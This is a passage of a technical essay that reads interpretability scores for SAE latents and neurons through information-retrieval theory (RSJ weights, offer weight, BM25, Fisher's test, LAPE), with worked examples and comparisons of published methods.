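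Papineni's assumptions do fit one task with latents, which is to describe a single text by the latents that fire on it. All of those latents fire on that text, so p is 1 for each, and IDF sensibly favours the ones that fire on few other texts.

The formula log(N/n) also resembles Claude Shannon's measure of information, in which rarer messages carry more information. Many authors have tried to justify IDF this way. Robertson objects that a term would then carry the same information whether or not it is in the query, so this justification doesn't explain why a search engine should ignore document terms that aren't in the query. The objection applies equally to latents.

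### Choosing components instead of ranking texts

A search engine that adds terms to a query needs a different quantity from the RSJ weight to choose them, and so does a researcher who is choosing components. Robertson and Zaragoza derive this quantity, the offer weight, by asking how much a new term would widen the gap between the average scores of relevant and non-relevant documents. Adding a term with weight w raises the average score of relevant documents by p × w and that of the others by q × w, so

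offer weight = (p − q) × w

With the RSJ weight as w, the offer weight is 5.46 for A, 4.45 for E, 3.27 for B, 0.09 for C and practically zero for D. C drops from second place to fourth without the need for a cut-off for rare components.

Search engines usually simplify further by leaving out q, which is tiny for most words, and ranking terms by r × w. This shortcut is less safe for components. Without q, B's offer weight would be 4.11 instead of 3.27, because B fires on almost a fifth of the contrast set. Neurons that fire on half of all texts would gain even more. A researcher who has counted the firings on the contrast set already knows q and has no reason to leave it out.

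Even the full offer weight measures only how well a component separates these two sets of texts. It ranks E above B, although E's wrong firings all come from a single unrelated topic. This order may be right for finding chemistry texts in this collection but wrong for finding a component that responds only to chemistry.

### Testing thousands of components at once

C's three firings might be a coincidence, and the counts allow a researcher to calculate how likely that is. Suppose that C fired on three texts drawn at random. The chance that all three are about chemistry is 200/10,000 × 199/9,999 × 198/9,998, or about 1 in 127,000. This is the p-value of the one-tailed version of Fisher's exact test, also known as the hypergeometric test. It is the probability of at least as many firings on chemistry as the researcher observed, if the component's firings had nothing to do with the topic. (It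 has no connection with the p in the RSJ formula.)

Biologists use the same test to check whether genes with a certain function turn up in a list of genes more often than they would in a random selection from a background list. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque, 2025) mentions a survey of more than 100 methods and tools based on this test and related ones. For a component, we can likewise check whether texts about chemistry turn up among the texts on which it fires more often than they would in a random selection of texts.

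The test is also closely related to TF-IDF. Sheridan and Onsjö compared the two on 10,421 news articles about the criminal case against Dominique Strauss-Kahn. They scored each term in each article twice, first by multiplying its share of the article's words by its IDF, then by taking the negative logarithm of the test's p-value. The two scores gave very similar results when used to find articles for a query and to pick the terms that best summarise an article. The agreement was strongest for summaries, and the term's share of the words could not explain it alone.

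Five years later Sheridan and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation. They start from TF-ICF, a variant that counts word occurrences instead of documents. It multiplies a term's occurrences in one document by log(all words in the collection / all occurrences of the term). Under mild conditions this product is a key part of the negative logarithm of the p-value. Extending the result to ordinary TF-IDF requires stronger conditions. All documents must have the same length, the term must occur in the document of interest, and every other document must contain it either equally often or not at all. TF-IDF exactly equals the negative logarithm of the p-value only in the limit of infinitely many documents, and only if every document that contains the term consists of nothing else. Sheridan and colleagues stress that these conditions are idealised.

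Their variant applies to the table of counts if we treat the whole chemistry set as the document and each text as a word. A component's score is then the number of chemistry texts on which it fires, multiplied by its IDF.

| Component | Firings on chemistry | IDF | Product | −log(p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 3.91 | 626 | 622 |
| B | 190 | 1.57 | 297 | 269 |
| C | 3 | 8.11 | 24 | 12 |
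| D | 0 | 8.11 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 180 | 2.76 | 498 | 463 |

The two columns on the right rank the components in the same order, and their values for A are nearly equal. For C, the product is twice as large as it should be. IDF alone failed as a score because it had no connection with chemistry, whereas the product also uses the number of firings on chemistry.

The test is useful mainly because there are so many components. If each of the 32,768 latents in an SAE like those of Clavié and colleagues fired on two random texts, about 13 would fire only on chemistry texts by chance. Each would have an RSJ weight of 5.51, higher than E's, so these chance matches could fill the top of the ranking. The simplest way to guard against this is to divide the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of components tested, which gives about 1.5 in a million. C's p-value is 7.9 in a million, so C fails,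 even though the same result would be convincing for a latent a researcher had chosen in advance. C would pass if it fired on a fourth chemistry text and still on no others.

B and E pass by enormous margins because the test only checks whether a component is associated with chemistry, not how specific the association is. Collecting twice as many texts roughly doubles the negative logarithm of the p-value for every component with a real association, but hardly changes its RSJ weight. With enough data, even a component that fires only slightly more often on chemistry texts becomes highly significant. So it makes sense to use the p-value to discard flukes and the weights to compare the components that remain.

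The test also assumes that the texts are independent draws. If all three of C's texts came from the same exam paper, C might be responding to something peculiar to that paper, and the true chance of a coincidence would be much greater than 1 in 127,000. Counting by token makes this problem worse. The surest check is to recompute the weights of the best components on new texts. These weights will usually fall somewhat, because the highest of thousands of estimates are partly high by luck.

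### From evidence to claims about the network

Of the four claims about what it means for a component to carry a concept, the theory directly supports detection. If A's firing rates are accurate, the odds that a text is about chemistry are multiplied by about 196 when A fires and divided by about five when it doesn't. This holds for texts that resemble those in the two sets, with the same labels and firing threshold. The calculation doesn't yet account for how strongly A fires.

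The theory also resembles probing. As Robertson observes, a sum of RSJ weights is a linear classifier of the kind machine-learning researchers call naive Bayes. Each RSJ weight comes from one component's counts, whereas training a probe adjusts all the weights together and can account for overlap between components.

The theory can't support claims about what a component affects. In Robertson and Zaragoza's diagrams of its assumptions, relevance determines how likely each term is to occur, and no arrow leads from a term to anything else. Removing the word "acid" from a document would lower its score for a chemistry query but would affect nothing else in the model. In a network, two latents that fire on exactly the same texts would have identical counts and therefore identical weights, even if later layers depended on only one of them.

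## Weighing how strongly a component fires: the theory behind BM25

The RSJ weight ignores how strongly a component fires. If A barely crosses its threshold on one text and reaches fifty times that level on another, both texts count equally. Search engines had the same problem with words, since a document that contains "acid" ten times is more likely to be about acids than one that contains it once. In the theory behind BM25, an assumption about why words repeat determines how much the extra occurrences should count.

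### A hidden state behind the counts

Several writers had noticed that words of little use for indexing are scattered roughly at random across a collection, while specialty words are not. In *A probabilistic approach to automatic keyword indexing. Part I*, Harter (1975) modelled specialty words with a mixture of two Poisson distributions. A Poisson distribution describes how often something happens when it has many chances to happen, each with the same small probability. If the average count is m, the probability of a count of c is mᶜe⁻ᵐ/c!.

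*Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval* (Robertson and Walker, 1994) uses Harter's mixture to weight search terms. In this version, a document is elite for a term if it is about the concept the term stands for. We can't observe eliteness directly. We can picture an author who decides what a document will be about and then fills a fixed number of word positions. Each position has a small probability of holding the term, which is higher in elite documents. The term's count therefore follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λ in elite documents and a lower mean μ in the rest.

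The model also assumes that relevance is linked to the count only through eliteness. Once we know that a text is elite for "acid", the exact number of occurrences says nothing more about whether it is a chemistry text. Let u be the share of relevant documents that are elite, and v the share of non-relevant ones. Then

P(c | relevant) = u × Poisson(c, λ) + (1 − u) × Poisson(c, μ)

and the formula for non-relevant documents has v in place of u. As with the RSJ weight, a count of zero gets a weight of zero:

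weight(c) = log( P(c | relevant) × P(0 | non-relevant) / (P(c | non-relevant) × P(0 | relevant)) )

Suppose that half of the chemistry texts are elite for "acid", along with 2 per cent of the others, such as texts on pickling or car batteries. Elite texts contain the word three times on average. The weights then depend on how often the word strays into texts that are not elite:

| Occurrences of "acid" | Weight if μ = 0.1 | Weight if μ = 0.01 |
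|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 3.81 | 3.84 |
| very many | 3.84 | 3.84 |

Both columns level off because repeating "acid" can only make us more certain that the text is elite. Some elite texts are about car batteries, and more repetition can't rule those out. The ceiling is close to 3.89, the RSJ weight eliteness would have if we could observe it.

This limits what we can learn from how strongly a polysemantic component fires. E fires on chemistry and on tennis. A strong activation might show that E has detected one of its two topics rather than noise, but it doesn't show which one. By contrast, Robertson and Zaragoza point out that if eliteness and relevance coincide exactly, the weight has no ceiling and rises in proportion to the count. A component that responded only to chemistry would behave like this, so a weight that levels off is a sign that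 the component and the label don't quite match.

### The curve in BM25

The exact formula has four unknowns for every term, all of which depend on a property that nobody can see. An earlier attempt to estimate the two Poisson means from data had brought little benefit. Robertson and Walker therefore looked for a simple curve that also starts at zero, rises with the count and levels off. They chose c/(k1 + c) and multiplied it by the ordinary RSJ weight, as a substitute for the unknown weight of eliteness. A common version also multiplies by k1 + 1, so that a single occurrence in a document of average length gets exactly the RSJ weight. With a correction for length, the factor is

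c(k1 + 1) / (c + k1 × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

The constant k1 sets how fast the curve levels off. In a document of average length, the factor reaches half its ceiling when the count equals k1. The constant b sets how strongly length matters, from not at all (b = 0) to in full proportion (b = 1). With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, the factors are:

| Count | Average length | Twice the average length |
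|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| ceiling | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Going from one occurrence to ten nearly doubles the weight, while the next ninety add about a tenth.

Multiplying by k1 + 1 raises every term's weight by the same proportion, so it doesn't change a ranking, but the weight can no longer be read as a log odds ratio. A's weight of 6.86 could rise to 15.1, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.6 million, and 10,000 texts can't support a ratio that large. Leaving the multiplier out allows the result to be read as evidence.

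BM25's curve always rises fastest at the start, but the exact weight can be S-shaped. In the column for μ = 0.1, for example, the second occurrence adds far more than the first. Robertson and Walker suggested an S-shaped alternative but did not test it. Such a curve might suit components whose weakest firings are mostly noise.

Robertson and Walker consider two reasons why a document might be long. Its author may use more words to say the same things, in which case a term's count should shrink in proportion to length. Or the document may cover more topics, like several short ones joined together, in which case a term that is frequent in one part should keep its full count. Real collections contain both kinds, so b usually lies between 0 (no correction for length) and 1 (full correction). The theory doesn't determine the value of b or k1. Robertson and Zaragoza report that a k1 between 1.2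 and 2 and a b between 0.5 and 0.8 worked well in experiments, though the best values vary with the documents and queries.

### Measuring the curve instead of assuming it

A researcher with labelled texts can avoid most of this guesswork. The weight formula works for any property that takes a few distinct values, including "silent", "weak" and "strong". Suppose that A fires weakly on 20 chemistry texts and 32 others, and strongly on 140 chemistry texts and 8 others. It stays silent on the remaining 40 chemistry texts and 9,760 others. Adding 0.5 to each count as before, the weights are

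weak: log(20.5 × 9,760.5 / (32.5 × 40.5)) = 5.02

strong: log(140.5 × 9,760.5 / (8.5 × 40.5)) = 8.29

The RSJ weight of 6.86 did not distinguish between these two. The offer weight, which measures how far a component separates the average scores of the two sets, rises from 5.46 to 6.28 when strong firings count for more than weak ones.

This method assumes nothing about Poisson distributions, k1 or the shape of the curve, so it can also handle neurons whose middle range of activation signals the concept. But it needs more data, because each extra level of strength divides the same firings into smaller groups. A component like C, with only three firings, has too few to divide. BM25's fixed curve makes more sense when labels are scarce.

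### Does a component have a hidden state at all?

Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, found a way to test for hidden structure without any labels. They used 85,432 news stories from 1989, in which "boycott" occurred 1,009 times and "somewhat" 1,013 times. If a word's occurrences fall at random, so that a single Poisson distribution describes them, the expected number of stories containing it is

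stories × (1 − e^(−occurrences / stories))

This gives 1,003 stories for "boycott" and 1,007 for "somewhat". "Somewhat" actually occurred in 979 stories, close to chance, while "boycott" occurred in only 676. A story that mentions a boycott is usually about one, so the word comes up again.

Church and Gale compared 53 words of nearly equal frequency in this way. "Governors", "festival" and "gang" were among the most concentrated, and "noting" and "heading" among the least. The differences held up fairly well in news from other years. In a wider sample, the departures from chance were largest for words of medium frequency, so Church and Gale conjectured that the best keywords are among them. IDF, by contrast, gives the most weight to the rarest words, however they are distributed.

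The same check works on a component if we count the tokens on which it fires. If A fires on 1,200 tokens and the 10,000 texts are equally long, random scattering would spread those firings over about 1,131 texts, but A fires in only 200. If the texts differ in length, the expected number is the sum over all texts of 1 − e^(−rate × tokens), where the rate is the fraction of all tokens in the collection on which the component fires. Comparing components works best when their rates are similar, as Church and Gale did with words.

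Neighbouring tokens complicate the check. A long chemical name may take up five tokens, and a component that responds to the name may fire on all five. Those five firings would look like concentration even if such names were scattered at random. Counting each unbroken run of firings as one event removes the most obvious part of this effect.

A component can depart far from chance without carrying the concept. If E fires on six tokens in each of its 630 texts, the same number of firings placed at random would be expected to fall on 3,148 texts, so E departs from chance almost as much as A does. A component that responds to French or to computer code would also pass this test. The test doesn't work for very rare components, because three firings placed at random would be expected to fall on three different texts anyway.

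A departure from a single Poisson also doesn't show that the hidden state has only two values, because other models can also produce concentrated counts. Church and Gale found that a model by Slava Katz fit much better than a single Poisson. In Katz's model, some documents have no chance of containing the word, and its rate varies continuously among the rest. Cummins, Paik and Lv (2015), in *A Pólya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval*, model repetition as reinforcement, where each use of a word makes the next more likely. For example, an author who has written "pavement" tends to keep using it rather than switch to "sidewalk".

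### What activations would have to be like

BM25's theory applies to activations only if they behave like counts, come from two regimes, and give more evidence the stronger they are. Document length also needs a sensible equivalent in the network.

BM25 was designed for counts, such as the number of tokens on which a component fires, but researchers often add up the activations instead. The sum mixes how often a component fires with how strongly, and it depends on an arbitrary scale. With k1 = 1.2, activations of 0.5 and 5 get factors of 0.65 and 1.77. If another SAE produces the same activations multiplied by ten, the factors become 1.77 and 2.15, and most of the difference disappears. Text search has a similar problem when it weights occurrences. For one web search task, Robertson and Zaragoza list a tuned k1 of 27.5 in a system that multiplied occurrences in titles by 38.4. *Interpretable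 Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) avoids the problem by recording only whether a latent fires, on the grounds that the magnitude of activation isn't yet well understood.

Two regimes are easiest to see when a histogram of activations has two humps. *ContextBench* (2025) deliberately includes a few such latents among its 205 hand-picked ones and notes that others have described them as particularly high-quality. That suggests they are worth looking for, though a hand-picked set can't show how common they are. Also, these histograms show activations at single tokens, whereas eliteness is a property of a whole text.

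The idea that stronger activations are better evidence has better support. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports automated ratings of latents from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The inputs with the strongest activations closely matched the proposed interpretations, and the match became looser as activations weakened. For example, a latent for transit infrastructure also fired weakly on instructions about which holes to use for particular mechanical parts. *From What to How* (2025) reports that in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, a latent's interpretability correlated more strongly with its strongest activations than with how often it fired, at least before taking logarithms. This compares different latents, so it doesn't show how evidence grows with activation strength within a single latent.

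Length is the part of BM25 that carries over least naturally to activations. Robertson and Zaragoza say that measuring length in characters, words or distinct terms works about equally well in text search, because the formula uses only length relative to the average. With activations, some researchers use the total activation of all latents, which can be high because a text is long or because its latents fire strongly. The number of times a latent fires also doesn't always grow in proportion to length. Of the two most frequently active GPT-2 small latents that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes, one fires more and more later in the context, and the other fires more earlier in the context. Doubling a text's length would more than double the count for the first latent.

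The length correction also doesn't change the RSJ weight, so random firings on long texts can still inflate the counts in the table.

### Search engines with latents for words

The most direct test of the fit is to run BM25 on latents and see whether it finds the right documents. Clavié and colleagues did this with retrievers, neural networks trained to turn texts into vectors so that a query's vectors resemble those of relevant documents. They trained an SAE on each retriever's final-layer activations for ordinary web text, without changing the retriever. To index a document, they used the square root of each latent's summed activations as its count in BM25. They treated queries the same way and used the query's activations as additional weights.

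The method takes the square root because a sum of activations isn't a count. Its default k1 for latents is 8, much higher than is usual for words. With both choices, the factor levels off more slowly as the sum grows. A sum of 1 gets a factor of 1, while a sum of 100 becomes 10 after the square root and gets a factor of 5. Ordinary BM25 with k1 = 1.2 would give the sum of 100 a factor of only 2.17.

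Clavié and colleagues tested the method on BEIR, a collection of 15 search benchmarks. The scores below measure the quality of the first ten results, averaged over the benchmarks. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Its own scoring | BM25 over its latents |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, not trained for retrieval | not tested | 0.245 |

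BM25 over ordinary words scored 0.419. Contriever and Nomic compress each text into a single vector, while GTE-ModernColBERT keeps one vector per token and loses accuracy when BM25 replaces its more detailed comparison. The gain for Contriever is substantial, but the gain for Nomic depends on tuning BM25 separately for each benchmark. On the 14 benchmarks with results for both settings, the latents averaged 0.536 with tuning and 0.527 without, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own scoring.

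The contrast was much larger on LIMIT, a benchmark built to expose what a single vector can't represent. Contriever placed 2.7 per cent of the relevant documents in its top 20, compared with 51 per cent for BM25 over its latents and 95 per cent for ordinary BM25. So Contriever's activations contain a good deal of information that its single vector doesn't capture.

Clavié and colleagues attribute BM25's advantage on latents to the latents' frequencies, which are nearly Zipfian, like those of words. They compared the latents with SPLADE, a retriever trained to assign weights to vocabulary words, including words that aren't in the text. SPLADE's training discourages very common terms, so its frequencies look less like those of language. On five benchmarks, replacing SPLADE's usual dot product (the sum of the products of matching weights) with BM25 lowered its score from 0.568 to 0.455. For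 Nomic's latents, the same change raised the score from 0.381 to 0.582.

This shows that BM25 suits the latents, but not which part of BM25 helps, since the dot product lacks IDF, saturation and length correction. The appeal to Zipf's law is also weaker than it looks, because none of the derivations of IDF assumes a particular distribution of frequencies. IDF is useful only if frequencies vary, since it gives equally common terms the same weight, but a wide spread of frequencies doesn't show that rare latents deserve more weight. That depends on how often they fire on relevant documents.

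Common latents can matter too. Removing the most active 1 per cent of latents lowered Nomic's score on one large collection by 1 per cent, and removing the top 10 per cent lowered it by 8.3 per cent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that very frequent latents in language models track things like position in the text and parts of speech. IDF gives such latents less weight, even though the model may rely on them.

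*Decoding Dense Embeddings* describes an earlier search engine, CL-SR, which represents each passage by the latents of a single vector. Clavié and colleagues describe its scoring as a dot product, but its formula includes BM25's saturation, length correction and IDF. There are no tokens to add up, so CL-SR uses a latent's activation as its "count" and the vector's total activation as the "length", which may be unrelated to the passage's actual length. CL-SR scored 0.368 on a measure based on the rank of the first relevant passage, like the one Yang and colleagues used, compared with 0.183 for BM25 over words and 0.411 for the original vectors. Its SAE was trained on the collection it searched, an advantage Clavié and colleagues did not have.

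Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, applied the idea to images. Their model divides each image into 729 patches. They added up each latent's activations over the patches and kept the 16 largest sums. They argue that adding up activations is mathematically equivalent to counting words, so all of BM25's theory carries over. But the equivalence covers only the adding up, not the two hidden states that the theory also requires. Every image also has the same number of patches, so the length correction can't correct for length in the usual sense.

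The results are mixed. For photographs of 200 bird species, the top result was the right species 47.2 per cent of the time, against 76.7 per cent with the model's own vectors. The gap was much smaller for textures, at 74.7 against 76.2 per cent. The method works better as a first filter, because the top 200 results included a correct image at least 99.3 per cent of the time on all seven datasets. But 200 bird photographs picked at random would include the right species about 63 per cent of the time.

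Two further experiments by Han and colleagues help explain why BM25 works. When they let 128 latents fire on each patch instead of 16, the share of correct top results for birds fell from 50.8 to 3.8 per cent. They explain that nearly every latent then occurs in nearly every image, so IDF gives them all about the same weight. But when they kept only the 16 largest sums per image, a plain dot product did about as well as BM25 on most datasets, apparently because this had already removed the common latents that IDF would have discounted.

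### From a working search engine to a single latent

These search engines support the statistical side of the analogy. Latents vary widely in how common they are, and texts on the same subject tend to share the rarer ones. But a search score adds up many latents, so it can rank texts correctly even when some of those latents are polysemantic. Suppose that a chemistry query activates A, B and the polysemantic latent E, weighted by their IDFs. A chemistry text that activates all three scores 3.91 + 1.57 + 2.76 = 8.24. A tennis text that activates only E scores 2.76 and ranks far below. E also helps the search, because it raises the chemistry text further above a physics text that activates only B.

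Matching also requires only that the SAE treat queries and documents consistently. If one latent fires on half of all chemistry texts and another fires on the rest, the two may work well enough for search even though neither detects the whole concept. Clavié and colleagues had a language model classify their latents, and a manual check of 500 agreed with every classification. About a third respond to a particular word such as "bridge", a tenth to a narrow idea such as buying, and most of the rest to a broad topic such as archaeology. These categories cover the whole vocabulary, so the classification couldn't be used to identify a latent that responds to two unrelated things.

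BERT's latents came from the same procedure as the retrievers' latents, but without training for retrieval they made a poor search vocabulary and scored low. Someone looking for chemistry in an ordinary language model therefore can't assume that its latents behave like those of a retriever such as Contriever. The searches also don't show what a retriever itself does with a latent, because Clavié and colleagues discard the half of the SAE that rebuilds activations, so the latents never feed back into the network.

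In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, an SAE that used more latents per passage was better for search but had less coherent latents. To test coherence, a language model was given nine passages that strongly activate a latent and one that doesn't activate it, and was asked for the odd one out. It was right 85.9 per cent of the time with 32 latents per passage and 76.4 per cent with 128. The score for searching with the rebuilt vectors rose from 0.328 with 32 latents to 0.371 with 128.

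## Scores already in use, read as relevance weights

Most researchers looking for a concept's components use scores that were not derived from a theory of relevance. Chen and colleagues, who combined an IDF-like factor with gradients, are an exception. Nearly all of these scores still depend on two quantities from the theory: p, the share of inputs with the concept on which a component fires, and q, the share of inputs without the concept on which it fires. The RSJ weight depends mainly on the ratio of p to q, while the offer weight also depends on the difference p − q.

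### Entropy over languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that serve one language, such as French. They fed several models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded how often each neuron fired in each language. For models with gated neurons, they counted a neuron as firing whenever its gate value was positive.

Their score is called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). To compute it, divide a neuron's firing rates by their sum, so that they become shares s₁, s₂ and so on that add up to 1. Then take the entropy of the shares:

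LAPE = −(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + …)

The entropy is zero if the neuron fires in only one language and highest if it fires equally often in all of them. A low LAPE therefore means the neuron is language-specific.

LAPE is a gradual version of IDF over concepts. If a neuron fires equally often in m of l languages and never in the others, its entropy is log m. Subtracting this from log l gives log(l/m), the IDF of a term that occurs in m of l documents. Unlike IDF, LAPE doesn't need a rule for when a component "occurs in" a concept. A neuron that fires on a random 1 per cent of tokens in every language correctly gets the highest possible entropy, because its firing rate doesn't distinguish between languages.

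However, dividing by the sum removes the information about how often the neuron fires. The next table compares two neurons over four languages. The second fires a hundredth as often as the first.

| | Frequent neuron | Rare neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rates | 0.6, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.006, 0.0002, 0.0002, 0.0002 |
| Shares | 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
| LAPE | 0.40 | 0.40 |
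| RSJ weight for the first language | 4.30 | 3.41 |
| Offer weight for the first language | 2.49 | 0.02 |

The rare neuron fires on 0.6 per cent of 100 million French tokens, which is 600,000 firings and too many to be chance. It might respond to a few French words. But it doesn't fire on the other 99.4 per cent of French tokens, and LAPE gives it the same score as a neuron that fires on most of them. The RSJ weights of the two neurons differ only slightly, but their offer weights differ by a factor of more than 100, because the offer weight includes p − q.

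### Putting frequency back

Tang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion. From the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest LAPE, they kept only those whose firing rate in at least one language exceeded the 95th percentile of all firing rates. In Llama-2-70B, a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5 per cent of the tokens in some language. The frequent neuron in the table meets this criterion, but the rare one does not.

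In TF-IDF terms, entropy corresponds only to IDF. The threshold corresponds to term frequency, but crudely, because it reduces frequency to 0 or 1. A neuron that fires on 51 per cent of French tokens and on nothing else would fail the threshold, although it is more specific than the frequent neuron in the table.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages and describes the method as highly dependent on its thresholds. It uses cut-offs of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses the 95th percentile twice, first to remove neurons that are weakly active in every language and then to decide which languages each remaining neuron belongs to.

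Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, put frequency into the score itself. They wanted to include neurons that serve several languages but not all. Their revised score is

LAPE − λ × (the neuron's highest firing rate in any language)

and they again select the neurons in the lowest 1 per cent. The constant λ is set automatically for each model, so that neurons serving every language don't pass as specific. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a λ of 0.341. With this value, the frequent neuron in the table improves from 0.40 to 0.20, while the rare one stays at 0.40.

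This restores part of what term frequency does, but subtracting is weaker than multiplying. In TF-IDF, a term frequency near zero brings the product near zero, however high the IDF. Under the revised score, a neuron that fired on a single French token would have an entropy of zero and a score of almost exactly zero, which is still better than 0.20. Zhang and colleagues exclude such neurons with another threshold. They call a neuron specific if its firing rate is in the top 5 per cent of all rates for exactly one language, and a neuron that fired only once doesn't reach the top 5 per cent for any language.

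### LAPE on latents and on the five components

A latent rarely fires on half of all tokens in any language, so the thresholds for neurons don't suit SAEs. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted the method to latents as SAE-LAPE. They computed the same entropy, but required a latent to fire on more than 10 per cent of the tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the examples of some language. Its firing rate in every other language had to be below half of its highest rate. Of about two million latents in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 qualified as specific to one of 15 languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses both LAPE for neurons and SAE-LAPE for latents.

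The rule about half the highest rate is lenient by itself, since it would accept a latent that fires on 20 per cent of French tokens and 9 per cent of tokens in each of the other 14 languages. This latent's entropy is 2.68, close to the maximum of 2.71, and its firing only slightly more than doubles the odds that a token is French. The rule about 98 per cent of examples is much stricter. It makes sense for languages, because every French sentence is French throughout. For a topic like chemistry, it would reject all five components from the running example, since even B misses 5 per cent of the chemistry texts.

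To rank the five components by plain LAPE, we treat chemistry, tennis and everything else as three "languages", and assume that A's and B's wrong firings are spread evenly and that D never fires on tennis. C and D then tie for first with an entropy of zero, followed by A (0.06), E (0.69) and B (0.80). Requiring a firing rate of at least one half in some topic removes C and D and leaves the order A, E, B, the same as for the offer weight.

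E's entropy is log 2, which correctly shows that E responds to two topics equally, something the RSJ weight can't show. But entropy depends on how finely the researcher divides the topics. If we split the 9,300 remaining texts into 31 topics of 300, A's entropy rises to 0.89 and E's stays at 0.69, so E now ranks as more specific than A although neither has changed. A's few stray firings now add a small share in each of 32 topics, and together these shares raise its entropy more than the second topic raises E's. LAPE may therefore work better with a handful of languages than with a long list of concepts.

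### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE also misses any difference that doesn't affect whether a neuron fires. A neuron might fire on every token but more strongly in French, or its activation might always be negative but closer to zero in English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compares all of a neuron's activations instead, in four steps:

1. For each language, make a histogram of the neuron's activations.
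2. For each pair of languages, measure how much the two histograms overlap, from 0 (no shared values) to 1 (identical).
3. Split the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. The smaller group is the neuron's candidate set.
4. Select the neuron if that largest overlap is below a threshold, such as the lowest 1 per cent of overlaps in the model.

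The overlap is the sum of the two error rates of the best possible rule for using one activation to tell the two languages apart. If a component can only fire or not fire, the overlap is 1 − |p − q|. So the method drops the logarithm from the offer weight, keeps the first factor, and extends it to activations of any strength.

With the 33 topics from before, the overlap is 0.10 for E, 0.20 for A and 0.24 for B. E comes first, but the method correctly assigns it to chemistry and tennis together. C and D have overlaps close to 1, so rare components drop out without a separate rule. This could be a drawback for latents, because a latent that fires on 3 per cent of chemistry tokens and never elsewhere has an overlap of 0.97, and the method would reject it.

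*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports 2,972 single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4,587 for LAPE. Only 989 are in both lists. The difference is clearest for Chinese, to which LAPE assigns 715 neurons. The new method finds 27 for Chinese alone and classifies 93 per cent of its Chinese neurons as shared, most often with Japanese.

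Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in Llama-2-70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the six other languages. They suspected that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer neurons for it. Zhang and colleagues proposed that English neurons serve almost every language and so look general. A third possible reason is that many English neurons have negative activations on English text, as did 63 to 72 per cent of those the distribution-aware method selected in three models. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method still found only 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 780 for French.

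Histograms help even more when a researcher uses a gated neuron's full activation, the product of its gate and linear parts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate is positive on about a quarter of tokens, and the rate varies between languages. The product is positive on half of tokens in every layer, to within 0.002. LAPE relies on firing rates, which carry little information when computed from the product, but the histograms still differ in shape.

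### A cut-off and a sort

A much simpler rule comes from unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, looked for latents they could change to suppress knowledge about biological weapons. They measured how often each latent fires on text about the subject to be forgotten and on Wikipedia text to be retained. They discarded latents that fire on the retained text more often than a threshold, for example 0.01, and sorted the rest by how often they fire on the text to be forgotten.

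In terms of the relevance theory, the rule sets a limit on q and then ranks by p. Of the five components, B and E exceed the limit of 0.01, which leaves A (p = 0.8), C (p = 0.015) and D (p = 0). Sorting by p puts rare latents at the bottom without a significance test. Below the limit, q doesn't affect the ranking, so a latent that fires on 5 per cent of the forget text and 0.9 per cent of the retained text ranks above one that fires on 4 per cent of the forget text and none of the retained text. The choice of limit can also change which component ranks first, because raising it to 0.05 would include E, which would rank above A.

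Spärck Jones found that discarding common words made searches worse. Discarding common latents makes sense here, though, because someone removing a model's knowledge about weapons wants to leave alone any latent that activates on ordinary text.

### Differences between averages

Several scores use no firing threshold and compare average activations instead. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, introduced a ranking they call "probeless" because it requires no trained classifier. To score a neuron for a property such as grammatical number, they average its activations over the words with each label, then add up the absolute differences between all pairs of averages. With two labels, the score is the absolute difference between the two averages.

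If every firing had the same strength, this score would be |p − q|, which is 0.85 for E, 0.80 for A, 0.76 for B, 0.015 for C and 0.0003 for D. Without a logarithm, the ratio of p to q has little effect, so B scores nearly as high as A although it fires on the contrast set almost 50 times as often. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that stops firing on chemistry can rank as high as one that fires on it.

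With more than two labels, the original score doesn't show which label a neuron is about. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) uses a version that sums only the differences between one chosen concept and each of the others. With 33 topics, a component that fires on 90 per cent of chemistry texts and nothing else would score 32 × 0.9 = 28.8. E would score 31 × 0.9 = 27.9, because its comparison with tennis adds nothing. So this version barely penalises a component for responding to a second concept.

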